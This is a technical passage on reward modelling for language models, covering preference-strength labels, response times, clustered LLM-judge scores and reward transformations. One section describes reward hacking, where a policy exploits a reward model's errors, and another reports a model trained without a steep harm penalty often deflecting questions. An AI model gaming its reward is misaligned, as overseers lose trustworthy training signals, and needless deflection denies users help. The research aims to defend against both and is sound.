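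They suggest that developers either weaken the strongest preferences, though this represents those preferences less accurately, or ask raters to rank three or more responses at once. Their proof that longer rankings are less sensitive concerns the mathematics of ranking models, but longer rankings should also help for the simpler reason that a rater who ranks A, B and C has to compare A with B.

### Comparing closer responses

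A developer can avoid one-sided votes by pairing responses of similar quality, even when the goal is to measure a wide gap. Measuring a gap of 6 points with a standard error of 1 takes about 400 direct comparisons. If the developer adds two intermediate responses, so that neighbours are 2 points apart, about 86 comparisons in total give the same precision. This assumes that the gaps add up, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model.

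*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes two drawbacks of seeking out close pairs. People take longer to answer them, and the developer doesn't know in advance which pairs are close. The extra time may be the smaller drawback. In the study's model of decision-making, a choice between two equally preferred options takes about 2.5 times as long as a choice between options whose utilities differ by 5, excluding reading time, but it gives about 38 times as much information about the difference in utility.

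The second probably did more harm in the study's simulations. An algorithm that favoured close pairs did better than ordinary selection over a moderate range of preference strengths when it knew the true preferences and every question was treated as taking the same time. It did worse when it had to estimate the preferences and the extra time spent on close pairs was counted. Developers of language models can often start from a better estimate, since they can use an existing reward model to predict which responses are close. But that model's errors then affect which pairs raters see.

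### Asking how much better

Raters can also say how strong their preference is. For Llama 2, a language model from 2023, Meta's researchers had annotators call the chosen response significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and tried adding a *margin* m to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

In one version the margins for the four labels were 3, 2, 1 and 0. For a pair with a gap of 2, a margin of 3 raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73, so the model keeps learning from a strong preference after it has the order right. Margins make strong preferences produce wider gaps than weak ones, but they don't stop the gap on a unanimous pair from growing. With the earlier penalty of λ = 0.01, that gap settles at 5.8 with a margin of 3, compared with 3.4 without a margin.

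*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to use these labels. One multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences count more. The other treats a label as a probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The probabilities do determine the reward gap, because training settles where the predicted preference matches the probability, which is at a gap of 2.9 for 0.95 and 0.6 for 0.65. But the developer chooses the probabilities by hand, as with the margins, and nothing in the data shows whether they are right.

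Afsharrad and colleagues instead apply the ordered-category model described earlier to the gap between two scores. During training, they estimate the cut points between labels such as "slightly better" and "better" along with the scores. On new data, the model's predicted label was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

Strength labels help most with wide gaps. Suppose annotators say "significantly better" half the time when the gap is 4. If their judgments are as noisy as in the Bradley-Terry model, they say it 73% of the time at a gap of 5 and 88% at a gap of 6. Telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 then takes about 106 comparisons per pair, instead of 4,000 without the labels. But "significantly better" is the highest label, and at gaps of 9 and 10 nearly every comparison gets it, so those gaps are again hard to tell apart.

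Ordered labels don't remove the need for regularization either. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model can place every training example in the correct category, the fit has no finite best solution. Multiplying all the scores and cut points by 10 leaves every example in its category and makes the model more confident.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a method for models that play fictional characters, avoids expensive strength labels by computing a margin from the reward model itself. The margin is larger when the reward model, used as a text generator, assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model at ranking role-play responses, but the method also expands the training data, so the margin may not account for all of the gain. Because the margin measures the model's confidence,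 not the rater's, it turns negative and weakens the correction if the model assigns a higher probability to the worse response.

### Scoring with probabilities

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single unlimited score with a probability for each whole number from 1 to 9. The model reads one response at a time, and the chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

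$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(s_A=k)\,P(s_B<k)$$

For every recorded preference, training raises the probability that the preferred response, A, scores higher than the rejected response, B. Moving some of A's probability from a score of k to k + 1 raises this probability in proportion to B's probability of scoring exactly k. The researchers note that this pushes the scores of preferred responses toward 9 and those of rejected responses toward 1.

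The push disappears when a comparison is one-sided. If B is certain to score 3 or less, A wins whether it scores 4 or 9, so training on this pair doesn't favor either score. The researchers therefore also labeled responses by absolute quality as "bad" (1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) or "good" (7 to 9). Restricting each response to its range caused the same problem, since any good score beats any bad one. They fixed this by counting more score combinations as correct, so that training still pushes scores toward the ends of their ranges.

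They compared the methods on role-play data, using a combined measure of how well each model ordered responses and identified good and bad ones.

| Reward model | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Probabilities from 1 to 9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Probabilities with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

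Probabilities alone did barely better than margins, and most of the remaining gain came from the quality labels. The labels also made the model's confidence more accurate, reducing its calibration error on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

This approach still has a ceiling, because no response can score above 9. The researchers use the average of the distribution as the reward. When they tried the most probable whole number instead, performance fell by between 8.7% and 17.5%, mainly because so many responses tied.

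### Using response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average speed u equal to the difference in quality. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a and B when it reaches −a. The model predicts

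$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \text{average decision time}=\frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the average time is a² when u is zero. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2au. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, and decides more slowly but more consistently.

If a is 1, an even choice takes 1 unit of time on average, a gap of 5 takes 0.39 and a gap of 6 takes 0.33. Increasing the gap from 5 to 6 barely changes the choices but reduces the average time by 16%. The table compares how many observations per pair an evaluator would need if people followed this model exactly.

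| Gaps to tell apart | From choices alone | From decision times alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 66 | 1,700 |
| 2 and 3 | 230 | 170 |
| 5 and 6 | 4,000 | 190 |

Response times are not very informative about close pairs, where they vary a lot from one decision to the next, but they keep changing as the difference between the responses grows, even after the choices have become unanimous. They can also help order two responses that both beat a third. If people choose A over C faster than B over C, A is probably better than B. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves a version of this that doesn't rely on the drift-diffusion model, assuming only that choices get faster as the difference grows and that the noise is symmetric. This version requires comparing particular percentiles of the times instead of their averages. For a choice that people make 99% of the time, the relevant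 percentile is roughly the fastest 1%, so a developer would need hundreds of votes on each pair.

*Three tests of the idea* have used mostly simulated data. The first is *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. In its setting, an algorithm repeatedly asks a person to choose between two options and must find the person's favourite within a fixed time. The researchers combined the formulas above to get

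$$\frac{u}{a}=\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

where a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and times, then simulated further answers from the fitted models. Using times as well as choices consistently reduced how often the algorithm picked the wrong favourite. The participants' preferences were real, but the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by construction.

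Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to reward models, which see many different pairs and rarely the same one twice. Their method first estimates the typical decision time for each pair. If that estimate is 10% too high, a simple use of the formula makes the reward 9% too low. They therefore designed a loss in which such errors mostly cancel:

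$$\bigl(Y-(T-\hat t)\,\hat r-r\,\hat t\,\bigr)^2$$

Y is the choice (1 or −1), T is the observed time, t̂ is the estimated typical time, r̂ is a rough first estimate of the gap and r is the final estimate. If t̂ and r̂ are both 10% too high, r is only 0.9% too high. For linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. Their method also did better in experiments, including one with about 500,000 examples from a dataset of computer-generated images. But an existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers simulated all the choices and times.

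Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, makes weaker assumptions. It ranks comparisons by response time within groups, such as all those made by one annotator, and trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' rewards when the choice was faster. Only the order of the times matters, so one extremely slow answer can't distort the result. For a group with one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. On simulated data that included fast and slow annotators, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61–83% of the comparisons.

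The researchers then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowd workers' real preferences between language model responses. Response times did poorly. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points.

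Agreement requires more labeling than timing because each pair needs several votes, and it also has a ceiling. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four raters all choose the better response 60% of the time at a gap of 2, 97% at a gap of 5 and 99% at a gap of 6. Agreement can therefore distinguish moderate preferences from strong ones, but it does little to distinguish among strong ones.

### When slow answers don't mean close calls

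A rater may be slow because the responses are long, the topic is unfamiliar or something interrupted them. A tired rater may be fast because they didn't read the responses, and ResponseRank would treat that as a strong preference. In the Setswana labelling project, students weren't noticeably slower on the tweets they disagreed about, although the theory suggests they would be.

These distractions can easily cancel the benefit of timing answers. Suppose they add random variation with a standard deviation equal to the average decision time for an even pair. Telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 then takes about 4,100 timed answers per pair instead of 190, which is no better than using choices alone. Reading time for two long responses could easily vary by more than that.

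Supporters of using response times reply that developers can control for many of these differences by comparing each annotator only with themselves and grouping responses by length, as Kaufmann and colleagues propose. The loss function from Sawarni and colleagues also limits the error from misjudging how long people spend reading. These controls work in simulations, but grouping didn't make the response times in MultiPref useful. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that those times were unusually noisy because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several criteria and explain their choice. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that times from a simpler task would improve a language model's reward.

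Response times are also worth collecting because choices alone can misrepresent a group whose members disagree, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer A by 1 point and the rest prefer B by 5. A wins about 55% of the votes, although B is better by half a point on average. Because B's supporters decide faster, response times make it possible to recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater votes only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result for models that must infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Choices alone aren't enough in general, but adding response times solves the problem if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

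Echenique and colleagues' method assumes that all raters are equally cautious, which is doubtful for a mixed group of annotators. They tested it on simulated data and on real choices between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later, which take far less reading than choices between two chatbot answers. They note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, though doing so would take little effort. A developer recording them could let raters finish reading before the choice buttons appear, and time only the choice. The developer could also plant pairs with small, medium and large differences to check whether raters choose faster as the difference grows.

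## Model judges whose scores cluster near the top

Model judges often give good and mediocre responses the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score 5,000 pairs of responses, one response at a time. GPT-4 had already picked the better response in each pair. On a 1 to 5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the better response higher in only 50.1% of pairs, tied 42.5%, and got 7.4% in the wrong order. On a 1 to 10 scale, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

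Judges given the same instructions can differ a lot in how much of the scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges ten solutions to each of a set of research-level mathematics problems. Although half of the solutions were wrong, the scores from two Qwen judges clustered near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale.

Model judges' scores can also cluster below the top of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human raters on 258 essays by learners of English. When the human label rose by one level, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level. Errors in the human labels explain some of this shortfall, since the same calculation for one rater against another gives 0.50. But the judges also rarely gave high marks. The human labels were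 4 or 5 out of 5 in 36.3% of cases, and none of these judges gave such marks in more than 4.2%.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found that scores bunched in the middle when 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for people. Essays that people had scored 6 got an average of 4.0 from the models. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes the same avoidance of extremes in clinical scoring, where mistakes at the ends of the scale can change screening decisions. Sunkavalli's mixed results on four sets of essays show that models don't always compress scores.

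Models' ratings of themselves also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort and other qualities from 1 to 10. The models gave the maximum in 37.3% of confidence ratings but only 6.0% of effort ratings. Ratings with more spread tended to separate correct answers from incorrect ones better, although the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.32). Effort often predicted failure better than confidence did. A developer who wants to know when a model is likely to be wrong may therefore learn more by asking it how hard the task was than by asking how confident it is.

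### Why the scores bunch

Scores sometimes cluster because the outputs really are similar. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* found that judges' scores spread out when the material is more varied. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, report that an older Gemini model was poor at telling academic articles apart when it graded them, but all 246 articles came from three leading journals. Similar quality can't explain the Qwen judges' scores in mathematics, because half of those solutions were wrong.

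Girrbach and colleagues blame the lack of a reference point. Most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with, so they get high marks. This probably contributes, since judges give far fewer ties when they see both responses in a pair. But the GPT-OSS judges had no reference answer either and still spread out their scores, and the essay judges, who also had none, were too harsh.

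Training could explain why judges differ. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the crowded confidence ratings to alignment training, which may teach models to sound confident. To test this, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training. Model judges aren't always generous, however. Of the 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested, 12 gave essays lower average scores than people did.

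A third cause is the way a judge reports its score. A language model computes a probability for every next token, so it may assign some probability to a 4 and some to a 5. Printing one number discards that information. This loss explains many ties, but not why the probabilities favour high marks.

### Averaging over the probabilities

A developer with access to the token probabilities can calculate an expected score instead of using the printed one:

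$$\text{expected score}=\sum_k k\,P(k)$$

where P(k) is the probability of printing score k. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two outputs:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Output B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 5 | 4.6 |

A's expected score is 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.92 = 4.9. A judge that always prints its most probable score gives both outputs a 5, even though A's expected score is higher.

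Girrbach and colleagues tested this on ten collections of response pairs, breaking ties between printed scores at random. They also had the judges rank 22 language models' responses to 1,000 prompts, and compared the rankings with those of GPT-5-mini, a stronger model.

| Judge | Correct pairs, printed score (1–10) | Correct pairs, expected score | Rank correlation, printed score | Rank correlation, expected score |
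|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Expected scores improved three of these judges and made the fourth, whose probabilities were a poor guide to quality, much worse. A fifth judge, Prometheus, didn't follow the instruction to print only a score, so the method failed completely for it. Developers should test the method on their own judge before relying on it.

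For the three judges that improved, expected scores correlated with existing 1 to 5 ratings about as well as printed scores did. The main benefit of expected scores was separating responses that would otherwise tie, and rounding removes it. When Rao and Callison-Burch rounded expected scores to the nearest level on a set of dialogue ratings, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.7% with one way of asking the question and fell from 56.2% to 55.4% with another.

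An expected score also mixes quality with the judge's uncertainty. One output may have a lower expected score than another because it is worse, or because it is longer and harder to assess. Outputs that are all certain to get a 5 still tie.

### Scoring the same output several times

A developer who can't see the probabilities can sample the judge's score several times and average the results. In the example, with one score per output, A scores higher 28% of the time, the outputs tie 66% of the time and B scores higher 6% of the time. Averaging five scores per output changes these figures to 71%, 19% and 10%. The developer needs about 50 scores per output for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, whereas the probabilities give the exact averages in one pass.

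When Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores per solution, the larger Qwen judge ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. The Qwen judge's clustered scores evidently still contained useful differences. An average of only eight scores differed from the 64-score average by at most 5% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale that is half a point, which could still exceed the gap between two solutions that both score above 9.

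With this much averaging, the original scale hardly matters. The GPT-OSS judges ranked the solutions almost identically whether they scored them from 1 to 10, from 0 to 7, or just as correct or incorrect (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96).

Repeating the judgment doesn't help if the judge gives a 5 every time, and it can't correct an error the judge makes consistently. In Landesberg's test, repetition removed most ties without making the judge's choices much better. Combining different judges may not help much either when they share the same habits. The median score from the three best models in Rangel and Davalos's study agreed with people no better than the best model's score alone.

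### Reading scores from internal activations

Girrbach and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that predict quality from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They trained the probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, using the judge's activations from just before it printed its score.

Probes worked even where token probabilities did poorly. For Qwen3 14B, a probe of the judge's activations ordered 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the printed scores and 64% for expected scores computed from the token probabilities. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the probabilities did not reflect well.

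The researchers also trained probes without human ratings, by treating a strong model's responses as good and a weak model's as bad. These probes did about as well on pairs of responses. They did worse at ranking responses from many models, with a correlation of 0.37 for Qwen3 14B instead of 0.46, although the better probe had the advantage of training on similar prompts. Results also varied considerably between training runs. Probes require access to the judge's internals, so developers generally can't use them with a judge available only through a company's interface.

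A simpler method is to ask the judge whether a response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so this method can create a new ceiling and a new floor.

### Changing only the numbers

A longer scale reduces ties, but the extra distinctions may be random. These are results for three of the judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested on both scales:

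| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | Right, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 62% |
| | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

The longer scale helped the Llama judge and halved the InternLM judge's ties, but the InternLM judge did no better than chance on either scale.

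In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 13 numerical scales while keeping the answers, criteria and judge the same. They mainly used GPT-5-mini to judge its own answers to mathematics, science, coding and other tasks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave the top mark in 78.9% of cases. Many of those marks were probably deserved, because the tasks included mathematics problems that it usually solves.

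The researchers converted all scores to a common range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the 0 to 5 scale, 93.3 on scales up to 10 or 100, and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Across all the tasks and scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale. A developer who changes the scale between two versions of a model could easily mistake the resulting shift in scores for a change in quality.

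One reason scores cluster is that the judge favours certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases. Telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer made scores more consistent across scales. On one set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on the 0 to 5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. But 95.4% of the answers then got the maximum, so this instruction doesn't help a developer who needs to rank good answers.

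### Giving the judge something to compare

A reference answer shows the judge what a good response looks like. When Rao and Callison-Burch also gave a physician's ideal answer to Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, Jev's accuracy on medical yes-or-no criteria rose from 77.3% to 79.1%, only about seven more correct verdicts out of 406. Examples of work at each level may help more when scores crowd together, because they show the boundaries between marks. Rangel and Davalos cite earlier studies in which example essays substantially improved agreement with human scores.

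In direct comparison, the judge compares a response with another response instead of an ideal one. This greatly increased the gain that GPT-5 recovered in Landesberg's tests. The effect can be even larger for weak judges. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an essay study in which comparisons raised a small Llama model's agreement with human scores from 0.021 to 0.633, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

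### Why stretching the scores can backfire

If all of a judge's scores fall between 9 and 10, a developer can stretch them to fill the whole scale without changing their order. Girrbach and colleagues argue that expected scores can be rescaled freely for this reason. But stretching also multiplies the noise. If the gap between two systems and the standard deviation of their scores both grow tenfold, the developer needs just as many scores as before to detect the difference.

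Stretching the scores can do harm in training. Suppose two equally good responses score 9.1 and 9.2 by chance, and the developer divides scores by 10 to get rewards. With the KL penalty of 0.05 from earlier examples, the gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 1.2. If the developer instead stretches the range from 9 to 10 to run from 0 to 1, the gap becomes 0.1 and multiplies the odds by 7.4. Stretching the rewards tenfold has the same effect as making the KL penalty ten times weaker.

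Fitting the judge's scores to human ones can also increase large errors. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn how to convert the best model's scores to human scores.

| Method | Essays scored 5 or 6 by people that got the right score | Scores off by 2 or more | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, original scores | 9% | 6.6% | 0.575 |
| Best model, refitted scores | 53% | 19.6% | 0.538 |
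| Average of three models, refitted | 49% | 10.2% | 0.621 |
| Average of three models plus essay length, refitted | 71% | 3.2% | 0.758 |

The best model gave only whole numbers, so average and excellent essays often shared a score. Raising that score corrected the excellent essays but inflated the average ones. Adding essay length helped because it gave new information about how people score. But people may overvalue long essays, and the researchers advise against using length in decisions with serious consequences.

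Some judges' scores should be compressed instead. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked 20 pairs of programs much as a human rater did, but reported a quality gap 2.8 times as large. With only one human rater, it isn't clear whether the judge or the human was wrong. Before rescaling a judge's scores, a developer should check their order and the size of the gaps between them on outputs of known quality.

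### Tests on strong judges

The evidence for some remedies comes from much weaker judges than for others. The table lists the most capable judges in the studies above.

| Remedy | Judges tested |
|---|---|
| Expected scores | Open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Jev |
| Repeated sampling | GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B |
| Probes | Open models with up to 14 billion parameters |
| Different numerical scales | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus |
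| Reference answer | Jev |
| Direct comparison | GPT-5 |
| Refitting to human scores | Open models from 2026, such as GLM-5.2 |

Stronger judges are usually less sensitive to the numerical scale. When Kim and colleagues switched from the 0 to 5 scale to one from 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

It is unclear whether model judges use the scale as people do. Claude Fable 5.1's agreement with human essay scores was 0.748, about as high as agreement between people, but Rangel and Davalos tested it on only 50 essays. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried more expensive models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still scored below the human raters on average on most tasks.

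Some remedies may also be impractical with strong judges. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, so developers who use their models have to rely on repeated sampling, references or comparisons. Many strong judges also reason in writing before they give a score, and that reasoning may already point to one number, leaving little probability on the others. Sampling the whole judgment repeatedly, including the reasoning, may reveal more of the judge's uncertainty than the probabilities of the final token.

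## Where the training reward should flatten

Although flat feedback usually hides useful information, some researchers flatten the top of the training reward on purpose because they don't trust a reward model's highest scores. A policy trained to keep raising those scores may learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of writing better responses, a problem known as *reward hacking*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards with diminishing returns among the defences.

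Other researchers argue that training depends most on scoring the best responses accurately. They try to make scorers better at telling excellent responses from great ones.

### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a "good" response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. They want the policy to write what the original model would write if all its responses had to be good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by P(good), the chance that it is good. Raising P(good) to the power 1/β lets the developer control how strong the effect is.

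As shown earlier, ordinary training ideally multiplies that probability by e^(u/β), where u is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The two results match if

$$u = \log P(\text{good}) = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the response and the reference. The last step assumes the Bradley-Terry model. The slope of this reward is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the same curve as the weight of a pair in reward model training, so the reward is steep below the reference and nearly flat well above it.

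Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Their raw scores are 4.60 and 6.91 points above the reference's. If β is 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by e^2.31, or about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. With a β of 0.05, as in earlier examples, the factors are about 10^20 for raw scores and 1.2 for the log-sigmoid reward. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and that a reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

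The transformation also helps when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while B has chances of 99% and 45%. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses. But if the two judgments are independent, the log-sigmoid rewards add up to the log of the chance that a response beats the reference on both. That chance is 81% for A and 45% for B, so training favours A.

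Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with raw and transformed rewards. They judged the results with a larger reward model and with a prompted language model. The transformed reward did better at every KL divergence they compared. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

However, the derivation doesn't justify flattening the reward if the developer wants the best possible response instead of one that beats the reference.

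### A reward between 0 and 1

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method called Preference as Reward. It drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response beats the reference. The reference responses come from the model before training.

They tested it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method in which a second model, the critic, learns to predict the reward. Very large rewards are harder for the critic to predict and can destabilize training. The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model after one pass through the training data. The win rate is measured against the starting model, with a correction for response length.

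| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Scores clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Scores rescaled by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote about "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks".

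The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% overstates what a careful developer would gain, because it compares the models at the end of training. Stopping earlier would have avoided much of the damage, and Fu and colleagues report that their method only slightly improves the best version reached during training. The method's main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right time.

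Much of the benefit may also come from keeping the reward small. The KL penalty was weak, at 0.005, and in a separate test with raw scores, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which has no flat region, did almost as well as the sigmoid. But when training continued for a second pass, the win rate fell with rescaling and held up with the sigmoid, so flattening seems to help in long runs.

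The log-sigmoid method's poor result may partly reflect the same weak penalty. Its reference was at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the log-sigmoid reward is about three times as steep as the sigmoid for a typical response, so the penalty must be stronger to have the same effect. Comparing each method at its best penalty would be fairer.

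Fu and colleagues also found direct evidence that high scores are unreliable. The reward model's predicted chance that a response would beat the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, but less closely above that.

The method helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On one set of dialogues, a Llama model trained with raw scores saw its win rate fall from about 68% to 52% late in training, while with the sigmoid it ended near 62%. A Qwen model did slightly better with raw scores (84% against 81%).

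Fu and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by stabilizing the critic. GRPO also partly undoes the flattening when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses all score far above the reference:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the reference | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Advantage from raw scores | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 |
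| Sigmoid reward | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Advantage from sigmoid rewards | −1.47 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.23 |

The sigmoid rewards are almost equal, but the advantages are about as large as before. A developer who wants the reward to flatten under GRPO has to stop dividing by the standard deviation.

### A steeper penalty for harm

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics the idea that a good matters most to people who have very little of it. They choose a threshold τ for an acceptable score and use

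$$R = \begin{cases} \log(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau \\ b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau \end{cases}$$

Above the threshold, the reward rises more and more slowly. Below it, if b is greater than 1, the penalty is steeper than it would be with the raw score.

In the experiment, they applied this transformation only to the harmlessness score, with b = 2 and τ = 0, and added the raw helpfulness score. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Both raw totals are 1, but after the transformation the totals are −1 and 0.91.

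The new model won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons against a model trained on raw totals, excluding ties. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the steeper penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often deflected questions. When they removed the flattening instead, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly, so the gains came mostly from the steeper penalty.

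### Why errors among the best responses matter most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for accuracy at the top of the reward range. Victor Veitch, a co-author, also worked on the log-sigmoid paper.

Suppose the original model's responses to a prompt are ranked by true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A scorer uses the same scale but may put responses in the wrong order. Let q(u) be the true rank of the response that the scorer places at u. After ideal training, the average true rank of the policy's responses is

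$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

This is also the policy's win rate against the original model. The factor e^(u/β) gives high-scoring responses far more weight. If β is 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7%. The KL divergence depends only on β, so the formula can compare good and bad scorers after the same amount of change in the policy. It gives these win rates:

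| KL divergence | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Best 10% correct, the rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% | 47% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 64% |
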